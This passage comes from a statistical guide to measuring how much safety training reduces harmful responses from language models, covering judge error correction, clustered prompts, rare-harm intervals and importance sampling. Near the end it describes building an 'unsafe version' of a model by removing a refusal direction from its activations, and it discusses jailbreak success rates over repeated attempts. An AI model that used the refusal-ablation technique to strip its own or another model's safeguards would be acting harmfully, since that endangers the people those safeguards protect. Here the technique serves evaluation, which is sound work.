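Even if the judge's error rates stay the same, a prediction trained on old labels becomes biased when the harm rate changes, as in Lee and colleagues' simulation. Landesberg and Narayan measured this bias by varying the share of positive labels in the training data while keeping the share in the test data at 51%. The estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the training labels were positive and 0.14 too high when 70% were. The Rogan-Gladen correction again stayed nearly unbiased. A safety intervention is supposed to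 make harm rarer, so a score calibrated on the model before the intervention is likely to overstate the harm that remains.

### Borrowing calibration from earlier models

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) proposes a method that needs no reference labels for the new model. It uses many earlier interventions that the developer has evaluated with both a judge and human raters. For each one, the developer subtracts the judge's estimate of the benefit from the raters' estimate. To get an interval for the new intervention, the developer leaves out the most extreme of these differences and adds the range of the rest to the judge's new estimate. The interval moves down if the judge has usually overstated the benefit, and it widens if the differences have varied a lot.

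The guarantee requires the new evaluation to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The new gap is then equally likely to hold any rank among all the gaps. A 95% interval with 2.5% on each side requires at least 39 past evaluations, because with fewer the formula returns an infinitely wide interval. Few developers have run that many evaluations with human labels.

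An intervention is also hard to treat as a random draw, because the developer designed it to make the model behave differently from its predecessors. The judge may never have assessed responses in the new style. If the same judge helped to choose the training data or the best version of the model, that selection favours responses that the judge wrongly passes, which pushes the new gap in a known direction. Exchangeability is easier to defend across similar interventions than across all past models, and easiest when the developer had no access to the judge during training.

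Tan and Zrnic prove that coverage falls by no more than a penalty that measures how much the distribution of the gaps would change if the new evaluation were swapped with an old one. Giving more weight to the most similar past evaluations can reduce the penalty. But the developer can't calculate the penalty without knowing how the judge errs on the new model, which requires reference labels.

### What to do with the 400 labelled prompts

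The developer can check the judge and correct it with the same labels:

1. Choose the prompts at random and have raters label both models' responses to each one, without telling them which model wrote which response.
2. Compute the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate separately for each model, with intervals.
3. Compute the average residual for each model and for the paired difference.
4. Estimate the benefit with AIPW or PPI++ from these labels, whatever the test finds.

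In the example, the average residual is (80 − 105)/400 = −0.063 for the unprotected model and (36 − 43)/400 = −0.018 for the protected one. The protected model's residual is not significantly different from zero, so a developer who checked only that model might trust the judge. But the residual for the difference between the models is −0.045, with an interval of −0.071 to −0.019. The estimated benefit depends on this paired residual. Adding it to the judge's estimate of 0.150 gives 0.105, the AIPW estimate with f = J.

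The meaning of a failed test depends on which responses have labels. If the labels cover a random sample of both models' responses, as here, the corrected estimate remains valid, and the failure rules out only the judge's uncorrected estimate and any calibration carried over from the old model. Correcting by the average residual is enough here because the benefit is an average, although Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on this correction because it fixes only the average. The developer can still look for a better f, such as one that treats the two models' responses separately, as long as they do all fitting and any rewriting of the judge's instructions within the training folds.

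If the developer has labels only for the old model, no method described here gives a trustworthy interval. The developer should either label some new responses or withhold the estimate. If the judge does little better than guessing on one of the models, the average of the reference labels is safer. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable estimate.

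### When the raters disagree

All of these corrections bring the judge's labels into line with the raters' labels, so they cannot correct the raters' own errors. In the MLCommons study, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response treated the hazard as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave real help. A single reviewer then labelled each of the remaining responses.

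Timm and colleagues' raters agreed well by the usual standard, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Without seeing the earlier verdicts, reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the raters had differed, and changed 18 of the human labels. The judge had seemed to miss all five GPT-5.5 responses that the raters had labelled harmful, but the reviewers found all five harmless. This review makes the judge look somewhat more accurate than it is, because nobody reread the responses on which the judge and the raters agreed, and both may have been wrong about some of those.

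Random rater errors shrink the measured benefit. If raters mislabel 5% of responses at random, whether harmful or harmless, a true benefit of 0.110 appears as 0.099, and the interval centres on that smaller number. Errors that depend on a response's style are worse. Raters may label a response with warnings as safer than the same content without them. If the judge makes the same error, the residuals will average zero even though both are wrong.

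The evaluator can at least keep disagreement between raters from favouring one model by having the same rater label both responses to a prompt, in random order. If one person labels all the old responses and another labels all the new ones, any difference in their strictness changes the measured benefit. Having a second rater label a random subset shows how much the measured benefit depends on the rater. If one rater's labels give a benefit of 0.13 and another's give 0.09, the evaluator should report both figures beside the interval, because the gap comes from how the raters apply the definition of harm, and labelling more prompts will not close it.

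## Prompts that are not independent

The standard errors so far assume that the developer drew the 4,000 prompts independently. Evaluators rarely build a test set that way, because varying an old prompt is quicker than writing a new one. They may fill each of 200 sentence templates with 20 topics, translate one request into ten languages, or have a language model paraphrase a short list of requests. The turns of one conversation are also related, as are repeated attempts at one request. If safety training works on one prompt in such a group, which statisticians call a cluster, it probably works on the others, so a second prompt from the same cluster adds less information than a prompt from another cluster.

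### How much the standard error grows

Suppose the 4,000 prompts come from 200 templates with 20 prompts each. Let m be the number of prompts per template, σ² the variance of the influence values and ρ the correlation between the influence values of two prompts from the same template. Each prompt has m − 1 relatives, and each relative adds a covariance of ρσ², so

variance of the estimate = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

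The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With ρ = 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The standard error rises from 0.0132 to 0.0132 × √1.95 = 0.0184, which widens the interval from 0.081–0.133 to 0.071–0.143. The 4,000 prompts give as much information as about 2,050 independent ones. If the developer reported the narrower interval, its coverage would be about 84%.

The small correlation of 0.05 comes from a much larger correlation in the outcomes. The developer chose the labelled prompts one by one and counts each labelled error ten times, which adds a lot of noise that related prompts do not share. The covariance between two related prompts is 0.05 × 0.698 = 0.035. Dividing this by 0.158, the variance of D, gives a correlation of 0.22 between the differences themselves. Ignoring clusters therefore understates the standard error most in tests that seem the most precise. If raters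 had labelled every response, the design effect would be 5.2, and accounting for clusters would raise the standard error from 0.0063 to 0.0143.

Miller measured the effect on three public tests, using Anthropic models. The last column below follows from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Cluster | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
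| DROP | Questions about one passage | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | One mathematics question in several languages | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 1.10 | 93% |

Dependence between questions affects DROP and RACE-H by different amounts, although both are reading tests, so the type of test is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Part of the difference arises because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has between three and four.

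These ratios apply to a single model's score. In a comparison of two models, the difficulty that a passage or template poses for both cancels out, which can lower the correlation. But safety training may work much better on some templates than on others, and that variation does not cancel, so the evaluator has to calculate the clustering effect from the paired differences or their influence values.

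### What happens when the folds ignore clusters

If the developer assigns prompts to folds without regard to templates, the model that predicts a prompt's label trains on the labels of other prompts from the same template. A flexible model can learn the template's usual label and predict that. Its errors on held-out prompts are then smaller than they would be on prompts from new templates.

*Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (Shimizu, 2026) compared the two ways of splitting on 258,352 jobs posted by 24,923 requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. With each requester's jobs kept in one fold, boosted trees explained 33 to 36% of the variation in held-out pay. With jobs split individually, they explained 75 to 77%, and the standard errors of the final estimates fell to about 0.004. Shimizu clustered the standard errors by requester in both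 analyses, so clustering did not undo the effect of the split. The true answer is unknown for these data, but Shimizu suspects overfitting and keeps each requester's jobs in one fold in the main analysis.

The effect on the estimated benefit depends on how the developer chose which prompts to label. In the example, the developer chose each of the 400 prompts separately, so whether a prompt has a label is unrelated to whether others from its template do. R/p therefore still averages 1, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the folds split up templates. If the raters had instead labelled all 20 prompts in each of 20 randomly chosen templates, a model that memorised those templates would predict their held-out prompts well but have no such advantage on the other 180 templates. If every prompt in a template also had the same D, the model's errors on the labelled prompts would be zero, and so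 would the correction, as it was for the judge that memorised its labels.

Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, argue that folds usually don't need to keep related cases together. They prove that ordinary folds still remove the overfitting term in large samples if the clusters stay bounded in size, no two cases are perfectly correlated and the fitted model converges to the truth fast enough. An average of correlated errors is still centred correctly, and its variance still shrinks to zero if the dependence is weak enough. By their account, researchers borrowed the rule about keeping related cases together from cross-validation, where correlation does bias the measurement of how well a model predicts new cases. They also warn that standard errors still need adjusting.

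A large-sample result provides little assurance when only 20 templates have labels and the model is a fine-tuned language model. Keeping each template's prompts together sacrifices almost no training data in the example, because each f still trains on about 320 labels. It also makes it possible to measure how well f predicts on templates it was not trained on.

### The repair in four steps

1. **Choose the independent unit.** This is whatever the evaluator would draw afresh to repeat the test. If a language model paraphrased 200 requests in 20 ways each, the unit is the original request. If answers belong to prompts and prompts belong to templates, the unit is the template.
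2. **Keep each cluster in one fold.** With five folds, the developer puts 40 templates in each and trains f on the other 160.
3. **Add up the influence values in each cluster.** This turns 4,000 values into 200 totals, T.
4. **Compute the variance across clusters.** With C clusters and N prompts,

standard error = √[C/(C − 1) × Σ(T − average T)²]/N.

In the example, the totals have a standard deviation of 5.2, so the standard error is √200 × 5.2/4,000 = 0.0184. If the prompts were unrelated, the standard deviation of the totals would be about 3.7 and the standard error would be 0.0132 again. The formula works without an estimate of ρ and for any pattern of correlation within a template. When raters have labelled everything, the influence value is D minus the benefit, and the calculation is essentially Miller's clustered formula for paired differences.

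When clusters differ in size, the estimate is the average cluster total divided by the average number of prompts per cluster. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) proves a general cross-fitting result for such ratios, with the number of clusters as the sample size. Any bias left by the auxiliary models must therefore be small compared with 1/√200, not just 1/√4,000. Unequal sizes also require a choice of which average to estimate. If one template supplies 500 of the prompts, an average over prompts counts that template 500 times, while an average over templates counts it once.

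*Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning* (Karim, 2026) tested the whole procedure on simulated health surveys. One survey design sampled 60 clusters of people and the other 100, with about 20 to 25 people per cluster. When a varied ensemble of learning methods supplied the auxiliary models, nominal 95% intervals from whole-cluster cross-fitting covered the true value 93 to 95% of the time. Without cross-fitting, coverage was 89 to 91%, even with the clustered variance, and it fell to 18 to 22% when the ensemble was replaced by a random forest grown until it memorised its data.

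Some analysts keep clusters together only while choosing among models and then refit the chosen model on all the data. In Karim's simulations, this gave coverage of 85 to 88%, no better than ignoring the problem. The clustered variance was also necessary, because using the ordinary formula instead lowered coverage by another two to five percentage points with the less extreme learners, even though the design effects were only 1.2 to 1.4. Karim did not test cross-fitting with folds that split clusters, so the simulations do not contradict Balkus and colleagues.

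The developer can reduce the design effect before the test begins by using more templates with fewer prompts each. With the same ρ, 400 templates of 10 prompts would give a standard error of 0.0159. With 200 templates, adding prompts to each template could not bring the standard error below about 0.013, because the variation between templates would remain. The human labels should also be spread across templates. If prediction errors had a correlation of 0.1 within templates, labelling 20 whole templates instead of 400 scattered prompts would raise the standard error from 0.0184 to 0.0244.

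### Prompts that belong to two groupings

Suppose instead that the test consists of 200 requests, each written in the same 20 languages. Two prompts can now be related because they share a request or because they share a language. Clustering by request accounts only for the first kind of relation. If the correlation is 0.05 for a shared request and 0.01 for a shared language, the design effect is

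1 + 19 × 0.05 + 199 × 0.01 = 3.94,

and the standard error is 0.0262. The weaker correlation contributes about twice as much as the stronger one, because each prompt shares its language with 199 others. If the developer wants to know only the average benefit over these 20 languages, they are not a sample from a larger set, and clustering by request is enough.

*Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Chiang, Kato and colleagues, 2019) extends cross-fitting to cases that are grouped in two ways. Their standard error includes the products of influence values for every pair of cases that share a group in either grouping. In their theory, precision depends on the number of groups in the smaller grouping, which here is the 20 languages. They applied the method to sales of 557 car models in 20 markets. The estimated effect of price was similar whichever groupings they allowed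 for, but the standard error tended to be larger when they allowed for either grouping and was largest when they allowed for both.

Chiang and colleagues also propose forming folds by splitting the requests into K groups and the languages into K groups, which divides the grid into K² blocks. To predict one block, the evaluator trains f only on prompts that share neither a request nor a language with that block. With K = 2, which they recommend for some common regression methods, each f trains on a quarter of the data, or about 100 of the developer's 400 labels.

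Balkus and colleagues simulated a test of this kind 500 times and found that the special folds gave much worse bias and variance than ordinary folds in small samples. The difference disappeared as the sample grew. The loss of training data is a likely reason. Their proof assumes that no group grows with the sample, so it doesn't cover a full grid like this one, and the support for simpler folds comes from the simulation. For 400 labels, a reasonable compromise is to keep each request in one fold and use the two-way formula for the standard error.

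### Few clusters, and hierarchical models

The accuracy of the normal approximation now depends on the number of clusters. Suppose ten language models wrote the 4,000 prompts, 400 each, and the developer wants the result to hold for other prompt-writing models too. A correlation of 0.01 between results on prompts from the same writer gives a design effect of 4.99 and a standard error of 0.0295. That standard error is itself estimated unreliably from only ten clusters. The usual remedy, which Karim also uses, is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution. One group of ten independent clusters has nine degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.26 and an interval from 0.040 to 0.174. With five clusters the multiplier would be 2.78. If a single language model wrote all the prompts, the data contain no information about how results vary between writers, and the interval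 applies only to prompts from that writer.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, propose hierarchical Bayesian models as an alternative. A hierarchical model gives each cluster its own rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. In a simple version for one model's harm rate,

log-odds of harm = overall level + template's deviation,

where the deviations follow a normal curve whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. The analyst can add further levels for topics, languages or repeated answers. A Bayesian analysis also requires a prior, which is a distribution that states how plausible each value of the unknown quantities was before the test.

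The model estimates each template's result by combining its own labels with the average over all templates, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple normal model with the correlation of 0.22 from above, a template with two labelled prompts would get 36% of its estimate from its own labels and the rest from the overall average. With 20 labelled prompts, it would get 85% from its own labels. Partial pooling can therefore estimate the benefit for each template or topic from few labels, which a clustered standard error does not do. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional formulas unreliable.

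These gains depend on the model and the prior. Ten clusters provide little information about the spread between clusters, so the prior can largely determine the width of the interval. The analyst also has to check that the fitting algorithm has converged and that the chosen distribution suits the data. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary *HiBayES* describes a test in which AI agents solved many tasks either every time or never. A standard binomial model fitted these results worse than one that allowed extra variation. In a comparison of two language models, the hierarchical analysis gave similar differences to ordinary t-tests but more detail about their uncertainty.

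A hierarchical model still needs reference labels to correct the judge's errors. For estimating a single overall benefit from 200 templates, the clustered standard error is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. A hierarchical model is more useful when there are few clusters or when the developer wants a separate estimate for each topic.

### When earlier results decide what comes next

All the methods above assume that the evaluator chose the prompts without looking at the results. In many safety tests, the next prompt depends on the last response, or the evaluator stops testing a request after the first harmful response. The attempts are then no longer a random sample, and clustering doesn't help because it changes the width of an interval but not its centre.

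Suppose half of the requests draw a harmful response on 50% of attempts and the other half on 1%. The average rate for a single attempt is then 25.5%. The evaluator tries each request up to 90 times and stops at the first harmful response. Requests in the first half take two attempts on average, and those in the second take about 60. Dividing all harmful responses by all attempts gives 2.6%, because nearly all the attempts are on the safer requests. Computing the harmful share for each request and averaging the shares gives about 37%, because stopping right after a harmful response inflates the share. Testing more requests would make both numbers more precise without bringing them closer to 25.5%. Using only the first attempt on each request estimates the single-attempt rate without bias, because every request gets a first attempt regardless of the results.

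Published tests often report a different quantity, the share of requests with at least one success in up to K attempts. (A success here is a response that the judge counts as harmful.) Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how strongly it depends on K. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

probability of success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

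If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. A test that allows 90 attempts can therefore give a very different result from a test that allows one, even for the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold when attempts adapt to earlier responses or when requests differ in difficulty. An average rate of 1% could mean that every request succeeds 1% of the time, or that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. The share of requests that succeed within 90 attempts would be 60% in the first case and 1% in the second. An evaluator who wants the rate for 90 attempts therefore has to make 90 attempts at each request.

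The benefit of an intervention also depends on K, the number of attempts allowed per request. If every request had the harm rates from the example, 20% and 9% per attempt, the benefit would be 11 percentage points with one attempt, 28 with ten and almost zero with 90, because both models would then nearly always produce at least one harmful response. None of these figures is correct in general, so the developer has to choose K before the test, report it with the result and use the same K for both models. Nguyen and colleagues add that equal numbers of responses need not mean equal effort, which also depends on response length and any additional models used in the test.

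When each request has a fixed budget of K attempts, the developer can again use the simple paired interval. Y0 and Y1 record whether each model gives a harmful response within K attempts, and each independently drawn request supplies one value of D, however many attempts it took. Attempts may depend on earlier responses to the same request, provided the procedure is fixed in advance and starts afresh for each request. If the procedure uses responses to one request to choose attempts on later ones, the values of D are no longer independent. The evaluator then needs several complete, independent runs and should treat each run as one case. A conversation in which each turn responds to the last also supplies only one outcome, like a request with several attempts.

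If the labels are correct, stopping at the first harmful response saves money without changing Y0 or Y1. But if a judge decides when to stop, a false alarm can end the attempts before a truly harmful response appears. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. The judge in the example flags 3% of the protected model's harmless responses. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one response in 94% of requests that drew 90 harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the complete procedure, including how it selects and combines responses. The developer can do this by turning off early stopping for a random sample of requests and having raters review every attempt on them. The raters' verdicts give the reference value of D for those requests, which the developer can use in AIPW to correct the judge.

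Stopping the whole test early because of interim results also makes false findings more likely. Suppose the intervention has no effect, and the developer computes a 95% interval after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. The developer would then report a nonexistent effect about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of requests in advance or by using an interval designed for repeated looks at the data.

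## Rare harms and small samples

Modern language models seldom respond harmfully to everyday requests. Suppose the developer tests both models on 4,000 such requests and raters read all 8,000 responses. The unprotected model responds harmfully to four requests and the protected model to none. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval for the protected model's harm rate gives 0 ± 1.96 × √(0 × 1/4,000), an interval of zero width, which taken literally means that the model can never respond harmfully.

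The usual paired interval fails less visibly. D is +1 on four prompts and 0 on the others, so its mean is 0.0010, its standard error is 0.0005, and the interval runs from 0.00002 to 0.00198. This interval excludes zero, so it appears to show that the training works, but an exact test gives weaker evidence. If the training had no effect, each prompt on which the models differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The exact test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six such prompts, even if they all favour the same model.

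The central limit theorem is of little help here because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of harmful responses, not the number of prompts. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the usual 95% interval from 4,000 prompts contains the true rate about 91% of the time. With the same number of prompts and a rate of 1 in 4,000, this coverage falls to 63%, mainly because 37% of samples contain no harmful responses. With only 400 prompts and a rate of 1 in 1,000, coverage is 33%.

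### Intervals for zero or few harmful responses

If the true harm rate is r, the chance of seeing no harm on 4,000 independent prompts is (1 − r)^4,000. It falls to 5% when r is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%, so this is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate when the test finds no harm. If only 400 prompts have reference labels and none of the responses is harmful, the bound is about 3/400, or 0.75%. That is more than seven times the unprotected model's observed rate of 0.1%, so 400 harmless responses cannot show that the training helped.

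These bounds place the whole 5% error on one side. Three common two-sided intervals also work with small counts:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate r that lies within 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N) of the observed rate. The standard error comes from r, so it does not vanish when the count is zero.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate at which a count as high as the observed one, and a count as low, each have a probability of at least 2.5%. It guarantees coverage of at least 95% for any sample size.
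- A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

The table gives each interval in harmful responses per 10,000 prompts.

| Method | 4 harmful in 4,000 | 0 harmful in 4,000 | 0 harmful in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.2 to 19.8 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 3.9 to 25.7 | 0 to 9.6 | 0 to 95 |
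| Clopper-Pearson | 2.7 to 25.6 | 0 to 9.2 | 0 to 92 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 4.1 to 25.6 | 0.1 to 9.2 | 0.6 to 92 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared confidence intervals on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, based on the central limit theorem, contained the true rate in 92.5% of simulations, and it did so less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every test size. Few of the simulated rates were near zero, so the 92.5% average understates the problem for rare harms.

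For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents the software package evalstats for tests with 15 to 100 cases, also recommends Wilson. The choice matters little for an upper limit on rare harm, since the three upper ends in each column of the table differ by less than 5%, but it matters more at the lower end. When the expected number of harmful responses is just under 0.18, Wilson's coverage drops to 84%, because a single harmful response pushes the lower end above the true rate. A developer who needs guaranteed coverage can use Clopper-Pearson with little loss of precision.

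The two sources disagree about which interval to use for the difference between two models tested on the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired answers, which estimates both success rates and the correlation between them. In the evalstats simulations, the Bonett-Price interval, which they did not test, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than their Bayesian method, which deteriorated beyond about 125 cases. No bootstrap interval for paired yes-or-no data reached its nominal coverage, even at 100 cases.

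Rare harms give another reason to prefer Bonett-Price. Bowyer and colleagues fit their paired model by drawing 10,000 pairs of rates from the prior and weighting each pair by how well it matches the data. Only about two draws in a million would closely match a result of four harms against none in 4,000 prompts, so the 10,000 draws would probably include no close match.

The Bonett-Price interval is also easy to calculate. The evaluator adds two imaginary prompts, one on which only the unprotected model did harm and one on which only the protected model did, and then applies the usual paired formula. When the unprotected model did harm on four prompts and the protected model on none, the interval is −0.0002 to 0.0022, which includes zero. When neither model did harm on any of 400 labelled prompts, the interval is −0.0069 to 0.0069, whereas the usual formula without the added prompts gives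 an interval of zero width.

To test paired yes-or-no results, evalstats uses McNemar's mid-p test, which counts the observed result at half its probability. This lowers the p-value in the example from 0.125 to 0.0625. If five prompts all favoured the protected model, the exact test would give 0.0625 and the mid-p test 0.031, so the developer should choose the test before seeing the results. All these methods assume that prompts are independent. Having few clusters causes similar problems, even when harm is common.

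### When the labels are few and a judge supplies the rest

A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would add about 40 false cases to each model's count, though the unprotected model has only four real cases and the protected model has none. If the false-flag rate fell from 1.0% to 0.9% after the training, the drop would look like four more prevented harms, as many as the training really prevented.

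If raters again label a random 400 of the 4,000 prompts, there is a 66% chance that the sample contains none of the four harms. AIPW remains unbiased, but if f is the raw J, the judge's false flags raise the standard error to 0.0067, compared with 0.0016 for the human labels alone. Even using the best multiple of J as f would save only about 4% of the labels.

By default, evalstats does not report statistics corrected for judge errors when there are fewer than 15 human labels, and its guidance is to collect at least 30 per condition. These thresholds are too low for rare harms. If 1 in 1,000 responses is harmful, a random sample of 30 contains no harmful responses 97% of the time, and the upper confidence bound on the harm rate after 30 harmless responses is still almost 10%.

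A small labelled set may also show perfect agreement between judge and raters. If all 30 labelled responses are harmless, a judge that marks every response harmless will agree with the raters on all of them. PPI's correction would then be zero and add no uncertainty, as if the judge were perfect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests adding two imaginary labelled cases per condition, one where the judge wrongly flags a response and one where it misses a harm. With 30 real labels, the average error stays at zero, but its standard error becomes about 0.044. The evaluator should disclose the imaginary cases.

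With few labels, flexible corrections also risk overfitting. Van der Laan and van der Laan simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 20 labelled and 320 unlabelled cases, 1,000 times for each of two badly scaled scores. Nominal 95% intervals from isotonic calibration covered the true value 81.4% of the time for one score and 87.1% for the other, because the calibration curve overfits with so few labels.

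Leave-one-out calibration is cross-fitting with as many folds as labels. In the simulation, it raised coverage to between 90.5% and 92.5%, but the intervals were wider and the estimates less accurate. About half the simulated outcomes were positive, so 20 labels included roughly ten positive cases. A labelled set with only one or two harmful responses provides much less information for fitting the curve.

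The evaluator can instead use a simpler f, such as a straight line or a fixed prediction from earlier labels. But if none of the labelled responses is harmful, any line fitted to them is flat, and the judge's scores don't affect the estimate. The estimate is then the average of the raters' labels, and the evaluator should report an interval based on the count, such as the bound of 3/400.

### Labelling more of the cases the judge flags

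A judge with many false flags can still tell the raters where to look. Suppose the judge catches three of the unprotected model's four harms, and its true and false flags for both models fall on 83 different prompts. The raters label all 83 and a random 317 of the other 3,917. They still label 400 prompts, but the labelling probability is now 1 for flagged prompts and 0.081 for the rest. With f = 0,

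estimate = (sum of D on flagged prompts + 12.4 × sum of D on labelled unflagged prompts)/4,000.

Each of the three harms that the judge caught counts once. The raters have a 0.081 probability of drawing the one it missed, which counts 12.4 times (1/0.081) if they draw it and not at all otherwise. The estimate is therefore 3/4,000 = 0.00075 with probability 92% and 15.4/4,000 = 0.0038 with probability 8%, which averages to the correct 0.0010.

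This plan has a standard error of 0.0010, including the variation from randomly sampling the 4,000 prompts. Labelling 400 prompts at random, regardless of flags, would give a standard error of 0.0016.

A developer who trusts the judge more might label only 1% of the unflagged prompts, or about 39. In 99 evaluations out of 100, the raters would not see the missed harm, and the estimate would be 0.00075 with a reported standard error of 0.0004. In the other evaluation, the missed harm would count 100 times, giving an estimate of 103/4,000 = 0.026. This is 26 times the true value, and 97% of it would come from a single prompt. The estimator is still unbiased, but its true standard error is 0.0025, about six times the figure the developer would usually report.

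The evaluator can avoid this by setting a minimum labelling probability before the test. Capping the weights afterwards would also reduce the variance, but it would bias the estimate by undercounting harms that the judge missed.

Labelling flagged cases also does little to rule out unseen harm, because the upper limit on that harm depends mainly on how many unflagged responses the raters have read. If they find no harm from the protected model in the 317 unflagged prompts they label, the 95% upper limit is 35 harms among all 3,917 unflagged prompts. If they had instead labelled 400 of the 4,000 prompts at random and found none, the limit would be 28 among all 4,000.

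### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make harmful responses more common during the test and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt.

They draw k responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of writing response x, Q(x) the unsafe version's probability, and h(x) the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimator is

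estimate = (1/k) Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The unsafe version writes x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the weight. The expected value is therefore the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all responses, which is the original model's probability of writing a response that the judge marks as harmful. The unsafe version must give a nonzero probability to every response that the original model could write.

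If the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, 500 responses sampled from it have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. Suppose the unsafe version responds harmfully half the time, and its harmful responses occur in the same proportions to one another as the original model's. About 250 of its 500 responses are then harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is under 5% of the estimate.

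Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version by partly removing a direction associated with refusal from the model's internal activations while it generates a response. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing more of it produces more harmful responses but also makes the responses less like the original model's.

Researchers can keep the unsafe version close to the original model by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token (a word or part of a word). They can also switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by estimating which version comes closest to an ideal model that would generate only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original.

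The test covered five open models and 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. With the unsafe versions, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses per request. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. In smaller tests on sycophancy and made-up facts, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage grew as the behaviour became rarer.

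The comparison left out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

The weights can cause the same problem as a tiny labelling probability. Suppose the original model writes two kinds of harmful response, blunt instructions and instructions disguised as fiction, each with probability 0.00005. The unsafe version writes blunt ones half the time and disguised ones once in 100,000 responses. A blunt response then has a weight of 0.0001 and a disguised one a weight of 5. More than 99% of the time, 500 samples contain no disguised response, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value of 0.0001, with a small standard error. If one does appear, it adds 5/500 = 0.01, and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

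Mixing in the original model at every token limits the weights, but the limit grows with the length of the response. If the original model supplies half of each token's probability, the weight can reach 2 after one token and 1,024 after ten. Switching back to the original model partway through the response stops this growth, because both models then give the later tokens the same probability. Evaluators should check how much of an estimate comes from its largest weight, although this check cannot reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the sample.

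Importance sampling reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from sampling questions, and the probability of a rare harm can vary greatly between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19 under the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such changes, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 responses per request, Phi-4 produced at least one harmful response to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the worst rewordings.

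Estimates from 30% of the rewordings were also good predictors of the highest risk among the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every prompt in the 70% closely resembled one in the 30%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on new kinds of request.

To estimate the benefit this way, the developer would build an unsafe version of each model, run both versions on the same random sample of prompts, and calculate the standard error from the differences between prompts. This requires access to the models' weights, which the developer has but most outside evaluators do not.

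The judge's false flags also cause larger errors. In the example with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, harmless responses have a weight of about 2, because the original model writes them twice as often as the unsafe version does. One mistakenly flagged harmless response would add 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true probability. Raters should therefore read every flagged response that has a large weight, and a random sample of the rest, drawn with known probabilities.

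## Estimating the benefit from deployment records

In every comparison so far, both models answered the same prompts, but in deployment each conversation runs with only one version of the system. A developer may have switched a filter on for some users, released the trained model in stages, or kept only old logs from the unprotected model. Such records contain users' actual requests, which a test set can only imitate. However, every conversation is missing either Y0 or Y1, so nobody can compute D for any of them, and the estimate depends on why each conversation got the version it did.

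### The AIPW formula for a treatment effect

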